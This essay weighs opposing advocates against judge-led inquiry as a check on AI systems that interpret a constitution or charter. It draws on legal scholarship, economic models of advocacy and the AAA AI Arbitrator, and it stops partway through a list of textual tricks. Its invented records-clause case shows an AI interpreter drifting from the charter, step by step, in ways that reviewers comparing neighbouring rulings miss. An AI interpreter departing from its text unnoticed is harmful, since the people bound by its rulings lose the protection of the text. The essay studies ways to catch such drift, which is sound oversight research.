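# Adversarial advocacy as a check on AI adjudicators

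## Adversarial and inquisitorial courts, and the AI interpreter of a founding text

In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties find and present the evidence and arguments, and a judge decides between them. Common-law countries such as the United States mostly work this way. In an inquisitorial procedure, which is used in much of continental Europe, Latin America and East Asia, the judge or another official leads the search for evidence and law. Lawyers have compared the two for generations, usually asking which finds the truth more reliably.

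An AI system might one day interpret a constitution or charter, and it could drift from the text without its overseers noticing. One proposed check, borrowed from adversarial courts, is to have opposing advocates, human or AI, argue each disputed reading before the AI rules on it.

### How a dispute moves through each court

An ordinary dispute might involve a building contract that promises payment "on completion". The house is standing, but the garden wall has fallen down and the customer refuses to pay. The two sides disagree about why the wall fell and whether "completion" covers garden walls.

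In an adversarial court, the builder sues, and each side's lawyer interviews witnesses, collects documents and hires experts. Each lawyer then proposes a reading of "completion" in a written brief, supports it with earlier decisions and attacks the other side's reading. At trial, each lawyer questions their own witnesses, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines them. The judge rules on objections and otherwise mostly listens. At the end, the judge decides the case, or a jury decides the facts. The court mostly sees what one of the two parties, each with a stake in the outcome, chose to present.

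A German civil court would handle the quarrel differently. The builder files detailed pleadings that name the witnesses and attach the documents, and the customer answers in the same detail. According to IAALS, a legal-reform institute at the University of Denver, the legal scholar James Maxeiner admires how the judge works on the case from the beginning, frames the issues with the parties, and takes evidence only on material facts still in dispute. If both sides agree that a storm knocked the wall over, nobody testifies about the storm. The judge questions each witness first, usually thoroughly. The lawyers may add questions but tend to ask few, because a long list would suggest that the judge had done a poor job. The judge dictates a summary of the testimony, and the lawyers can suggest changes. They can also argue for a reading of "completion", but the judge is responsible for working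 out the law. The same judge then decides the case and gives reasons.

Officials do even more of the work in some criminal cases. In France, an investigating judge gathers the evidence and decides whether to send the accused to trial.

Neither label fits any country perfectly. The German plaintiff still chooses the claim and supplies the documents, and some comparative lawyers regard the German and American systems as variants of a single adversarial model. Italy's 1988 code of criminal procedure sits somewhere between the two types. Cavallini and Cirillo (2022), in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, describe a "partial convergence" in which common-law judges now manage their cases more actively, and they think civil-law courts could gain from giving the parties more of the lead. They decline to call either system superior, because history, institutions and the substance of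 the law explain the differences. That seems right for existing courts, but it is less help to someone designing a new one, such as a court with an AI judge. A designer can assign the jobs separately. For example, one person might look for evidence, another might propose readings, and a third might ask the questions.

### Facts and meanings

Much of the comparison between the two systems concerns questions of fact, such as why the wall fell, which an engineer or an eyewitness may be able to answer. What "completion" covers is a question about a text, so a witness can't have observed the answer. An interpreter has to work it out from the words, the rest of the document, the drafting history, earlier rulings and the consequences of each reading.

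A judge could, in principle, find nearly all of that alone. So one common argument for advocates, that they find things a judge never would, is weaker when the dispute is about meaning. Another argument still applies, because a judge who has settled on a reading may stop looking, while an advocate with a reason to dislike that reading will continue. Applying results about fact-finding to disputed texts therefore requires care. It is also harder to tell whether a court has read a text correctly. New evidence sometimes proves that a court got the facts wrong, but comparable evidence about the meaning of a clause rarely turns up.

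Many disputes raise both kinds of question. For example, whether an inquiry is open is a question of fact, but whether a document is "relevant" to it depends on both what the document contains and what "relevant" means.

### What an AI interpreter would be

A founding text is a constitution or charter with fixed wording that an adjudicator must apply. An AI interpreter would be an AI system whose rulings settle what that text requires. This is a much bigger role than legal research or drafting, because people would have to obey the rulings.

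*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes the setting in which an AI's interpretation of a founding text would matter most. It argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of values far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years or longer. Any such institution would face cases its founders never imagined, and someone or something would have to decide how the specification applies to them. If an AI system makes those decisions, the way it interprets the text will matter for as long as the institution lasts.

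Legal scholars have discussed the idea for ordinary courts. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) surveys this literature, in which Jack Kieffaber argues that robot judges would be better textualists (judges who hold to the words of a law) because they would be more predictable, and Eugene Volokh suggests that their opinions might be more persuasive. Hasday himself asks how anyone could show that a robot judge is more accurate than a human one, and he offers three ways. Everyone involved might agree that it is, someone might measure it against a benchmark, such as how well it matches appellate judges, or people might come to trust the process by which it reaches decisions. For such a process, he proposes a society of robot appellate judges that deliberate with one another, though he admits this borders on science fiction.

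The first two routes look poor for an AI interpreter whose rulings are final. People fighting over a constitution will seldom agree that the AI has read it correctly, and there is no higher court to provide a benchmark. That leaves the process, and one candidate is a hearing with opposing advocates.

The error that such a process has to catch is a departure, meaning a ruling or run of rulings that the founding text does not support on a fair reading. Departures can happen openly, as in Hasday's example of the strike zone in baseball. The rulebook defines the zone in three dimensions, so a pitch that clips the bottom of its front edge is arguably a strike. Human umpires usually call it a ball, and players and fans now expect that. Either the umpires have departed from the rule, or decades of shared practice have given the rule its meaning. Lawyers have the same argument about constitutions,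 and an AI interpreter would not end it. Baseball at least has a radar system to compare the umpires' calls with, while there is no similar instrument for checking rulings against a charter.

### How far AI adjudication has gone in 2026

The tools that courts and arbitrators use in 2026 are more modest than this. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, lists several. IBM is working with regional courts in Germany on systems for tasks ranging from case management to drafting judgments. The British government plans AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Courts. Research from Northwestern University suggests that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work. The EU's AI Act classes AI for the justice system as "high risk", which may slow adoption in Europe.

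The closest thing to a machine judge is probably the AI Arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit that administers private dispute resolution. It opened on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses, according to the Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The Association trained it on past construction awards and has since opened it to commercial cases. Both sides must opt in.

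Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February 18, the claimant files a statement with evidence and legal authority, the respondent answers, and the claimant may reply. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only those submissions. The AI summarizes them, the parties comment on the summaries, and the AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the Association's roster, can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

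How much the human arbitrator really decides is open to dispute. The American Arbitration Association's page for its *AI Arbitrator* describes the AI as "mainly" an analytical and summarizing tool, but under the rules both parties consent to have it make a "preliminary decision". Suttle quotes the Association's chief technology officer as saying that the concept is "to let the AI lead", with a human there to review and validate the output. The Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human responsible for catching any errors before the award goes out. These descriptions are compatible on paper, but we can't learn from the rules which is closest to the truth, because that depends on how often arbitrators rewrite the AI's drafts.

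A more important gap is that the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The procedure is adversarial until the AI forms a view, and after that the check is one person reading the draft. That person has both sides' submissions, and so is better placed than a pure reviewer (a person, panel or AI system that checks rulings without hearing opposing advocates). But if the AI has misread a clause, neither party can point this out until the award is final, when the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

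The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had issued no awards as of March, partly because both parties have to consent. The American Arbitration Association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster, but that figure must come from testing, because the Association was already giving it in October 2025, before the launch. The Association has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, in which the AI in effect hears only one side. The Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* describes the simulator as a single-party tool that uses the same reasoning to produce a simulated, non-binding decision.

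Courts have started to see challenges to human arbitrators who rely on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* covers LaPaglia v. Valve, in which the losing party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction without resolving the accusation. In Quebec, Suttle reports, the courts annulled an award that appeared to be largely AI-drafted. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses what seems to be the same Canadian ruling and raises the question of how anyone could detect AI use when there are no glaring signs, such as invented citations.

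### The records clause

An invented case shows how a departure might escape notice. Suppose a city's charter lets its security office keep records about residents "only where relevant to an open inquiry", and an AI interpreter rules whenever someone disputes what the office may keep. The first ruling concerns a man who is the subject of an open fraud inquiry. His bank records are plainly relevant, and the office keeps them. A later ruling allows the records of people who did business with him, since they may show where the money went. Then come the records of everyone who used the same bank branch, because investigators need to know what normal payments look like. Around the hundredth ruling the interpreter accepts that a record can be relevant before anyone knows how. By the two-hundredth it treats every record as relevant, since any record might help some inquiry. (A US surveillance court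 once accepted a reading not far from this.)

A reviewer who compares any ruling with the one before it, say ruling 147 with ruling 146, finds the same test, slightly different facts and a sensible reason for the small extension. The reviewer correctly finds no error in the step between the two. The problem appears only when someone compares ruling 200 with the charter. By then the word "only" no longer excludes anything, and "an open inquiry" has come to mean any inquiry that somebody might open one day. Small extensions also compound, so if every ruling widened the class of permitted records by 1%, the class would be more than seven times its original size after 200 rulings, yet no comparison of neighboring rulings would show a change larger than 1%.

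A more disciplined interpreter might do no better. Suttle describes a study by Posner and Saran in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied precedent correctly and was less swayed by sympathy for the defendant than real judges are. Those are good qualities in a judge, but in the records case the rulings move away from the charter because the interpreter follows precedent faithfully, and it is highly predictable throughout.

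A simple fix would be to have the reviewer compare every ruling with the charter as well as with the previous ruling. This might be enough, but "relevant" can be read narrowly or broadly, and the reviewer could treat each of the 146 rulings already approved as a reason to read it broadly.

An opposing advocate might have exposed the departure. Suppose one had appeared at ruling 147 for the resident whose records were at stake, solely to defeat the office's reading. The advocate could have gone back to the charter and asked the interpreter to name one record that the clause still forbids. But the advocate might instead have argued about ruling 146, as lawyers in precedent-minded courts tend to do, and lost on a small point. For any advocate to appear, someone would first have had to know that the office was keeping the records.

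## The case for opposing advocates

The best-known argument for opposing advocates is that a judge working alone tends to reach a conclusion too early. Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, and the lawyer John Randall made it in a 1958 report for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. They argued that the judge starts to see a familiar pattern in the evidence early in a case, and applies the usual label for that pattern without waiting for further proof.

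Fuller and Randall thought even a diligent, unprejudiced judge could fall into premature closure, which means settling on a familiar answer before hearing the alternatives. A judge needs a working theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant, but then holds on to that theory and takes in whatever contradicts it "with diverted attention". They thought opposing advocates were probably the only effective remedy. While two lawyers argue for incompatible accounts, the judge has to keep both in mind, and the losing lawyer will keep bringing up whatever doesn't fit the other's account.

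The legal-ethics scholar Monroe Freedman takes up this argument in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998). He describes a circular problem that even a careful investigating judge can't avoid. The judge can't decide which facts matter without picking a legal standard, at least provisionally, and often can't understand the standard without seeing the facts. The same problem arises when only a text is in dispute, because nobody can tell which drafting notes bear on the word "relevant" without some idea of what the word does in the clause. So the need for an early working theory should apply to any interpreter, including an AI. Whether the theory then crowds out contrary evidence is a psychological question. Fuller and Randall answered it from experience, and researchers have since tested it in experiments.

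### Premature closure over many rulings

Fuller and Randall described a judge who makes up their mind too early in a single hearing, but an interpreter that follows precedent could do so before the hearing begins. By ruling 147 in the records case, the AI interpreter has a standard label for these disputes, something like "background to a financial inquiry", and 146 earlier rulings to draw on. The next file looks much like the others, so it gets the same label. An advocate for the resident could argue that this file is different, or that the label never fitted the charter.

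Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, gives another reason to hear that advocate. He thinks adjudication differs from other kinds of decision-making because it guarantees that the people affected can present proofs and reasoned arguments. A baseball umpire is impartial but gives no such guarantee, so he doesn't adjudicate in Fuller's sense. On this view, an AI interpreter that settled the records clause without hearing the resident wouldn't be adjudicating either, however accurate its rulings were.

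Fuller adds that a decision reached through reasoned argument must itself be reasonable, which we don't demand of a vote or a bargain. This requirement could help later reviewers. If the resident's advocate asked the interpreter to name one record that the clause still forbids, and the ruling contains no answer, a reviewer can see the omission without having to think of the question.

Fuller also sees a limit to this kind of hearing. He imagines a court that finds a railway negligent because it built no underpass at a particular crossing. That crossing may be no different from the others, and building underpasses along the whole line might kill more people than it saved. The court can't learn this by hearing one injured person and one railway. He calls such problems "polycentric" because each part of the solution changes what the other parts should be, and he thinks nearly every case is polycentric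 to some degree.

In the records case, a ruling about one customer's bank records affects everyone else who used the branch, and none of them is at the hearing. Fuller thought courts could handle much of this difficulty by reading their precedents flexibly and reformulating them as unforeseen problems arose. That seems sensible for ordinary law, but it is risky under a founding text, because flexible reading of precedents is also how the class of permitted records grew.

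### What partisan lawyers do for a court

Freedman distinguishes Fuller's point about the judge's mind from his own point about the lawyers' motives. A skilled lawyer who wants to win will look hard for anything that helps the client and present it persuasively. If both sides have such a lawyer, the judge should hear everything relevant to the case.

He contrasts this with the case file that judges rely on in continental criminal courts. A magistrate is supposed to supervise its preparation, but a 1977 study of France, Italy and Germany by Abraham Goldstein and Martin Marcus, which Freedman cites, found that the police mostly compiled it themselves and that trial judges relied heavily on it. In the few cases where the defense lawyer took an active part, Goldstein and Marcus found "genuine probing trials". Boštjan Zupančič, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana, wrote that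 someone who opens a file containing only a police report and a prosecutor's request "cannot but be partial". An AI interpreter would be in much the same position if the security office wrote the file.

This evidence is old and comes from criminal cases. German civil judges start from both sides' pleadings, which should reduce the problem. But Freedman also cites a critic of those courts, Benjamin Kaplan, who later became a judge in Massachusetts. Kaplan studied them in 1960 and called the search for facts "neither broad nor vigorous". He concluded that more of the relevant evidence reaches American courts. His criticism and Maxeiner's admiration for the same system may both be fair, since a judge who takes evidence only on disputed points will look at less of it by design.

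Advocates can also change what officials do before a case reaches court. Freedman cites John Mitchell's account of a community where defense lawyers kept pointing out that drug prosecutions relied on one police officer's uncorroborated word. After four acquittals, the police began to use hidden transmitters and marked money. A security office that expected an opponent might similarly start writing down why each record was relevant before deciding to keep it. Mitchell's account is only an anecdote, but it suggests that advocates could be useful even if they contested a small share of the rulings.

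Critics of the adversary system object that doctors and historians look for the truth without hiring opposing lawyers. Freedman replies that both professions would often do better with more opposition. He suggests that a patient whose first doctor tends to favor radical surgery get a second opinion from a doctor who is generally skeptical of it. Agreement from a like-minded surgeon would be worth much less, and so would agreement from a reviewer who reads a charter the way the AI interpreter does.

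Freedman's historical example is S. L. A. Marshall's influential claim that 75% of infantrymen don't fire their weapons when they meet the enemy. Three historians eventually concluded that Marshall's systematic data collection appeared to be an invention. Freedman takes this as evidence that historians need challengers. It is also evidence that challengers can turn up without a courtroom, though in this case they took more than four decades.

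Much of Freedman's defense is that the right to a lawyer respects individuals and restrains the state, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. He accepts that experiments can't show that the adversary system is better at finding the truth. Residents may well deserve a hearing before the security office keeps their bank records, even if the hearing never changes the result. But this reason for having advocates is separate from the hope that they will catch departures.

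### Why pay two people to disagree?

Freedman argues that a partisan will search harder than a neutral official, and he cites an experiment in which partisan investigators did so when the first evidence went against their client. In *Advocates*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) worked out why partisans might search harder. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends their model.

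In the model, someone has to decide whether to change an existing policy. There may be a good reason to move it in one direction, a good reason to move it in the opposite direction, both, or neither. If she learns of a reason on only one side, she moves the policy that way, but she leaves it alone if she learns of no reasons or of reasons on both sides, which cancel out. She hires people to look for reasons, but she can't verify how hard they searched or prove what they found, so she has to tie their pay to the decision itself.

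Suppose each search costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and a single investigator wins a prize whenever the policy moves. He searches one side and finds a reason. He can collect the prize now, or spend another 1 searching the other side and have an even chance of losing it, so he stops. A bigger prize makes him more eager to stop. In a quarter of all cases, he will stop with a reason on one side when a second search would have found one on the other side too.

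Paying him for leaving the policy alone doesn't solve this. The payment for "no change" would have to be at least 2 higher than the payment for a change to make the second search worthwhile after a successful first one. But then he could collect the higher payment by never searching.

Now suppose she hires two advocates, one for each direction, and each wins a prize only if the policy moves their way. An advocate wins if their search succeeds and the rival's fails. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so a prize of 4 is worth 1 on average, which is exactly what the search costs. Each advocate will therefore search if the prize is at least 4, and both directions will be investigated. With a prize of 4, the two advocates together cost 2 on average, the same as the two searches. More generally, if a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the smallest prize that makes both advocates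 search is K/[x(1 − x)].

The single investigator does a little better when reasons are harder to find. If each search succeeds only a quarter of the time and he has to commit to both in advance, a prize of 8 will persuade him to do both, which costs his employer 3 on average. Two advocates would each need a prize of about 5.3, and together they would still cost 2 on average. But if the single investigator can see the result of the first search before starting the second, he goes back to stopping as soon as he finds something.

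Beniers and colleagues point out a problem when the two advocates search at the same time over a longer period. If one finds a strong reason early, the other can only hope for a draw. If a draw pays nothing, the second advocate stops searching. The employer can pay for draws, but then advocates sometimes get paid without finding anything.

The proposed solution is for the advocates to take turns. The first searches and reports. If the first found something, the second gets a prize for forcing a draw; if not, the second gets it for winning. With the numbers above, the second advocate's prize need only be 2, because it now depends on just one search. Courts do something similar when the claimant files first and the respondent answers. But taking turns takes longer, or leaves less time for each search.

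In the records case, the existing policy is the test that the interpreter used in its previous ruling. Suppose the office's lawyer looks for a reason to widen the test before each of 200 rulings and succeeds half the time. If nobody opposes the office, the interpreter will widen the test about 100 times and never narrow it. If an equally good advocate appears for the residents, the interpreter will widen the test about 50 times, narrow it about 50 times and leave it unchanged in the rest.

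On average, then, the test ends up where it started. These numbers are invented, and chance alone would often leave the test ten or so steps from its starting point. But the charter's text should help to correct this drift. If the charter supports a narrow reading, then the wider the test gets, the more easily the residents' advocate should find good reasons to narrow it.

I find this argument for advocates more convincing than the appeal to lawyers' natural zeal, but it depends on the employer being unable to check the search directly. Someone running an AI investigator might be able to. If they could inspect everything it looked at, they could instruct a single system to search both sides instead of setting up a contest. But a log of where the system had looked might not show whether it had seriously tried to build the less convenient argument.

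### When a judge can learn from interested parties

The model that Beniers and colleagues use also assumes that advocates can't forge or conceal what they find. Real lawyers can at least withhold evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts study parties who can withhold information but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose.

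A sophisticated judge in this setting treats silence as evidence. If the security office's lawyer doesn't produce the minutes of the charter's drafting, she infers that they don't help the office, because the lawyer would have produced them if they did. She may not need competition between the parties, but she has to know what kind of information exists and what each party wants. An unsophisticated judge learns only what somebody shows her, and Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough to make up for this.

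Competition between the parties helps the judge when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Information that hurts one side then helps the other, which will disclose it, so the judge needs less knowledge and shrewdness. The same can happen when the judge is trying to promote the parties' welfare. In other settings, she needs both competing parties and skepticism about what they tell her.

These conditions look fairly easy to meet when the dispute is over what the records clause means. The charter and the earlier rulings are presumably public, so the residents' advocate can produce whatever the office leaves out. But a capable AI interpreter could read them too, so advocates would mainly help by making it take the other reading seriously.

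If only the office knows why it kept someone's bank records, the resident's advocate can't show that the reason was a poor one. So the interpreter has to be suspicious when the office offers no explanation.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, shows how a court could build that suspicion into its rules. He compares an arbitrator who relies on her own investigation with one who hears two self-interested parties. He assumes that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, which favors the inquisitorial procedure. The adversarial procedure is still strictly better, because it lets the arbitrator allocate the burden of proof.

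Intuitively, an arbitrator learns much more when a party who would probably have the evidence produces none than when her own search turns up nothing, because she may have looked in the wrong place. So it makes sense to rule against such a party unless it proves its case.

In the records case, the office should therefore have to show why each record is relevant to an open inquiry. The interpreter dropped that requirement around the hundredth ruling, when it accepted that a record can be relevant before anyone knows how. After that, the office no longer lost when it couldn't show how a record was relevant. An advocate who understood the burden of proof would have fought hardest over that ruling.

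Shin's result is only limited evidence against real inquisitorial courts. In a 1996 version of the paper, Shin defines the inquisitorial procedure as one in which the arbitrator decides on the basis of her own investigations, whereas a German civil judge also has the parties' pleadings. A judge who leads the inquiry could also place the burden of proof on the office without an opposing advocate. In other economic models, competition makes informed parties disclose less, so none of these results establishes a general law about courts.

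### Two sides, equally able, who want opposite readings

All these arguments assume that somebody opposes the office. A resident may not know about the records, or may know but have little reason to act. In the example above, an advocate needs a prize of at least 4, so a resident who values the deletion of the records at 3 won't pay for the search. Winning might be worth 50 to the office, because if it wins it can use a wider test in every later case. The court could make up the difference by funding the resident's advocate.

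The advocates also need to be about equally skilled. If the resident's advocate succeeds in only one in ten searches while the office's advocate still succeeds in half, the resident's chance of winning falls to one in twenty, and the smallest worthwhile prize rises to 20.

Finally, the two sides have to want opposite readings of the text, not just opposite results. The resident wants the records gone, and the easiest way to achieve that may be to show that the office has confused two customers with the same name. The resident then wins, but the broad reading of "relevant" still stands. Freedman notes that American courts can let additional parties join a case, or hear from an amicus curiae, a non-party who offers the court arguments or information. This would help if anyone outside the dispute cared about the reading itself.

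A court could instead assign a lawyer to argue for the narrow reading. Freedman is wary of advocates who belong to the court. He describes a conference of 25 prominent American professionals, mostly lawyers and judges, who considered putting advocates on the court's staff and assigning each a side. They dropped the idea because they feared that separating advocates from clients "might beget worse". Freedman also warns of a Bulgarian treason trial in which the defense lawyer declared that he had to help the prosecution find the objective truth. The lawyer ridiculed his client's defense, the court convicted the client, and the state executed him. The authorities later decided that the verdict was wrong.

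## The case for inquiry led by the judge

Critics of adversarial procedure would rather have the judge, or some other official without a client, lead the search for evidence than leave it to the lawyers. A client pays a lawyer to win, and often the truth would make the client lose.

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge in New York, made the argument famous in *Courts on Trial* (1949). He contrasted a "truth" theory of trials with a "fight" theory, which holds that courts learn most when each side tries as hard as it can to win. He pointed out that lawyers who fight to win also rattle honest witnesses, spring surprises and keep quiet about evidence that hurts their case. He compared these tactics to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation.

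Frank also conceded that partisan lawyers sometimes find evidence that a dispassionate inquiry would overlook, and that they alert judges to fine points of law. He wanted to curb the fight rather than abolish it, and to have the government take some responsibility for finding evidence in civil cases. Bankowski (1981) explains in *The value of truth* that Frank worried about how trial courts gather facts, and that he thought legal scholars should pay more attention to those courts and less to appellate ones. So this "slashing attack", as Bankowski calls it, leaves room for advocates in disputes about what a text means.

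### Frankel's duty to disclose

Marvin Frankel (1975) took up Frank's complaint in *The Search for Truth* after nine years as a trial judge. When two sides contradict each other about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, and that side's lawyer can't serve both the client and the truth. Without lying, the lawyer can avoid listening to the client's tape recordings, shop around for an obliging expert, or stop asking questions just before the answers become awkward. The court waits for whatever the parties present and almost never knows what they have left out.

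Frankel didn't think American judges could fix this by asking more questions. Without an investigator's file, he wrote, the judge is "a blind and blundering intruder" who may expose one side's secrets and never suspect the other's. The judge may also pursue an idea that the lawyers have already explored and dropped. Frankel intervened less over the years, although he admitted that Charles Wyzanski, a trial judge he greatly admired, had moved in the opposite direction. But Frankel wondered whether a judge with a file would do better.

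Frankel himself proposed changing what lawyers owe the court. Under his draft rule, a lawyer would have to tell the court and the opponent about relevant evidence they didn't plan to use, unless it was privileged. The lawyer would also have to correct false statements and misleading omissions by the client or a witness, and question witnesses to bring out the whole truth. Ignorance would be no excuse if the lawyer could have learned the facts through reasonable diligence. Frankel took key phrases from a securities regulation, and remarked that lawyers could hardly call a standard unattainable when their business clients already had to meet it.

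Frankel raised the main objections himself. Clients might not want to pay for a lawyer with divided loyalties, and a bar that worked so closely with the court might protect people less well against the state. Freedman would put most weight on the second. Frankel agreed that liberty should come first if there were a real conflict, but doubted that the choice was so stark.

In the records case, this objection is strong only for the resident's side, because a lawyer who had to give the security office damaging information would defend the resident poorly. But a court could impose the duty on the office alone, much as American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused.

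### Tullock and the cost of misleading a court

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Trials on Trial* (1980) that adversarial trials are wasteful. In his view, much of the money in a case comes from the party in the wrong, who spends it on misleading the court, and the other party then has to spend more to counter this. An inquisitorial court can spend its whole budget on getting the answer right.

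A Tullock contest, a simple economic model, illustrates this. Suppose a case is worth $80 to each side, and the evidence makes each dollar spent by the party in the right three times as effective as a dollar spent by the other. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effective spending. In equilibrium, both sides spend $15, and the party in the right wins three times out of four. If both had spent only $5, that party would still have won three times out of four, so $20 of the $30 they spent did not change either side's chance of winning.

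The result depends on what the money buys. In this contest it buys persuasion, and the strength of the evidence is fixed before anyone spends anything, whereas in Dewatripont and Tirole's model it buys a search, without which nobody finds anything. Legal spending presumably buys both. A lawyer may find a reason nobody had noticed on the first day with the charter's drafting notes, but probably won't find one by rewriting the brief a fifth time. Tullock's argument is therefore a stronger case that parties spend too much than that they should spend nothing. It also assumes that one party is in the wrong from the start, which is less clear when a clause has two plausible readings.

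### Langbein's German model

The legal historian John Langbein did the most to make Germany the model for American reformers, with *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). He dismissed one of the usual defenses of American trials, that cross-examination is the greatest engine for discovering truth, as "nothing more than an article of faith" (quoted in Bryant, *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*).

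*The American Advantage* (Gross, 1987) restates Langbein's account of the German system, in which the judge reads the pleadings and then tries to settle the case. If that fails, the judge calls the witnesses who look most useful. If their evidence is enough for a judgment, the case ends. Otherwise the judge tries another line of inquiry at a further hearing. An American case involves much more work, because the two sides duplicate each other's preparation and each has to prepare for anything that might come up at a single continuous trial.

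German judges stop as soon as they can, but they skip evidence only when it can't change the result. That makes their approach safer than that of the lone investigator in the last section, who found a reason on one side and never searched the other. *The German Advantage Revisited*, which Bohlander wrote from experience as a German judge, gives the example of a driver who claims 25,000 marks for repairs to his Mercedes. He has witnesses to prove who caused the crash but offers no evidence of what the repairs cost. The court dismisses the claim without hearing anyone, because the claim would fail even if the witnesses proved who was at fault. If he does offer full evidence, the judge hears his witnesses to the crash first, and calls the defendant's only if the driver's are believable. This rule wouldn't tell a judge when to stop in a dispute over the word "relevant", because one more drafting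 note might always change the reading.

Langbein (2012), in *The Disappearance of Civil Trial in the United States*, adds a historical argument. Medieval English jurors were supposed to know the facts already or find them out before the trial, so judges had no need to investigate. When later jurors arrived knowing nothing, the parties' lawyers took over the investigation and the judges stayed passive. If this is right, the passive common-law judge is a leftover from the medieval jury, and nobody designed the role to prevent premature closure, though it might do so anyway. But a designer whose court has no jury can't cite tradition as a reason to keep the judge passive.

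Some critics thought American culture would never accept German procedure. Langbein (1997), in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law*, replied that such stereotypes hide the injustices and inefficiencies of the American system. Either way, the objection has little bearing on a new court with an AI judge.

### Did Langbein idealize German courts?

Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied to Langbein in 1988. As Bohlander summarizes their article, they accused him of drawing broad conclusions from little data. They asked how a judge could know at the start which issue would decide the case, and argued that an active judge will prejudge it. They also cited Caesar-Wolf's study of how German judges dictate summaries of testimony, as evidence that judges may distort what witnesses say or steer them toward the judge's own view of the case. As a safeguard, the law requires the court to read or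 play back the recorded statement to the witness and the parties. The parties may waive this when the judge has dictated the statement onto tape in front of them, and Bohlander reports that they usually do.

Bohlander thinks both sides got German practice partly wrong. Langbein described judges who investigate the facts, but Bohlander says courts almost never start investigating unless something in the parties' pleadings prompts them to. A judge who investigated without that prompt might look biased and face a motion for disqualification. The lawyers don't investigate much either. In Bohlander's time as a judge, no lawyer ever looked for evidence that the client didn't already know about. They relied on the court to tell them what was missing.

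German judges have a duty to warn the parties about crucial defects in their cases and give them a chance to repair them. By the 1990s, appellate courts were enforcing this duty so strictly that judges more or less had to tell lawyers how to fix their pleadings. Bohlander describes a case in which a witness testified that he knew nothing about the matter and had no idea why he had been summoned. The judge let him go and dismissed the claim. The appellate court reversed because it held that the judge should have asked the witness again, more thoroughly, whether he really knew nothing.

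German judges mostly direct a search that the parties carry out. This still seems to be true. Chambers' *Litigation 2026* (2026) describes German courts as working out who must prove each disputed fact and what evidence that party has offered.

Allen's worry about prejudgment is harder to dismiss. Bohlander replies that a judge has to decide what matters before calling witnesses, to avoid wasting everyone's time, and that the judge's view may change as the evidence comes in. But a judge who does this is forming the kind of early theory that worried Fuller, who expected it to become fixed. Gross calls Fuller's claim "no more than a reasonable hypothesis" and thinks the opposite may be just as likely, because a judge who can investigate can also test a first guess and reject it. We expect good doctors to do this with a first diagnosis. If Gross is right, the danger depends less on human psychology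 than on how well a country selects, trains and supervises its judges.

The evidence on results is inconclusive. Gross accepts that German courts are cheaper and quicker than American ones, but not that Langbein has shown them to be more accurate. Outsiders can rarely check whether a judgment was correct, and most disputes never reach judgment. The savings may not extend to other judge-led systems. Spamann, in *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement*, compared first-instance courts and found no systematic difference between common-law and civil-law countries in cost, duration, complexity or formalism. Common-law countries did better on a subjective measure of how enforceable contracts are than those in the French tradition, but worse than Germany and Scandinavia. This suggests that how well a country runs its courts matters more than its legal tradition.

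### What changes when the dispute is about words

Langbein quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought that more than a hundred lawsuits arose from disputed facts for every one in which the law was in doubt. If Blackstone was right, a system that is good at investigating facts will resolve nearly every lawsuit, which helps Langbein's case. An AI interpreter of a founding text would face a much larger share of disputes about what the text means, so many of the complaints about advocates would matter less.

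Lawyers can't coach a charter as they might coach a witness, and hidden documents are less of a problem if the relevant texts are public. Frankel was much kinder to lawyers who argue appeals, where the disputes are mostly about law. He thought their work consisted of scholarship, analysis and judgment, and that it needed "candor as well as artistry" to be effective. But he repeated a complaint by Irving Kaufman, chief judge of the federal appeals court in New York, about oversized briefs, wrong citations, misstated facts and missed points.

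The tricks that remain are mostly ways of handling text, and the records case offers room for several:

- **Selective quotation.** Suppose the charter's drafters wrote that financial records "may show where money went, but the office should keep only those of named suspects". The office's lawyer quotes the first half. An opponent can repair this in one line, and so can any reviewer who looks up the passage.
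- **Buried concessions.** Perhaps the office promised during the sixtieth case that it would never keep the records of people with no link to a suspect, and the interpreter relied on that promise. Eighty rulings later, the promise survives in a footnote. The office's lawyers may remember it, but a resident's lawyer who is new to these disputes probably won't know to look.
- **Volume.** The office can file 300 pages that discuss all 146 earlier rulings. The resident's lawyer may have a week to answer, and a human judge will skim.

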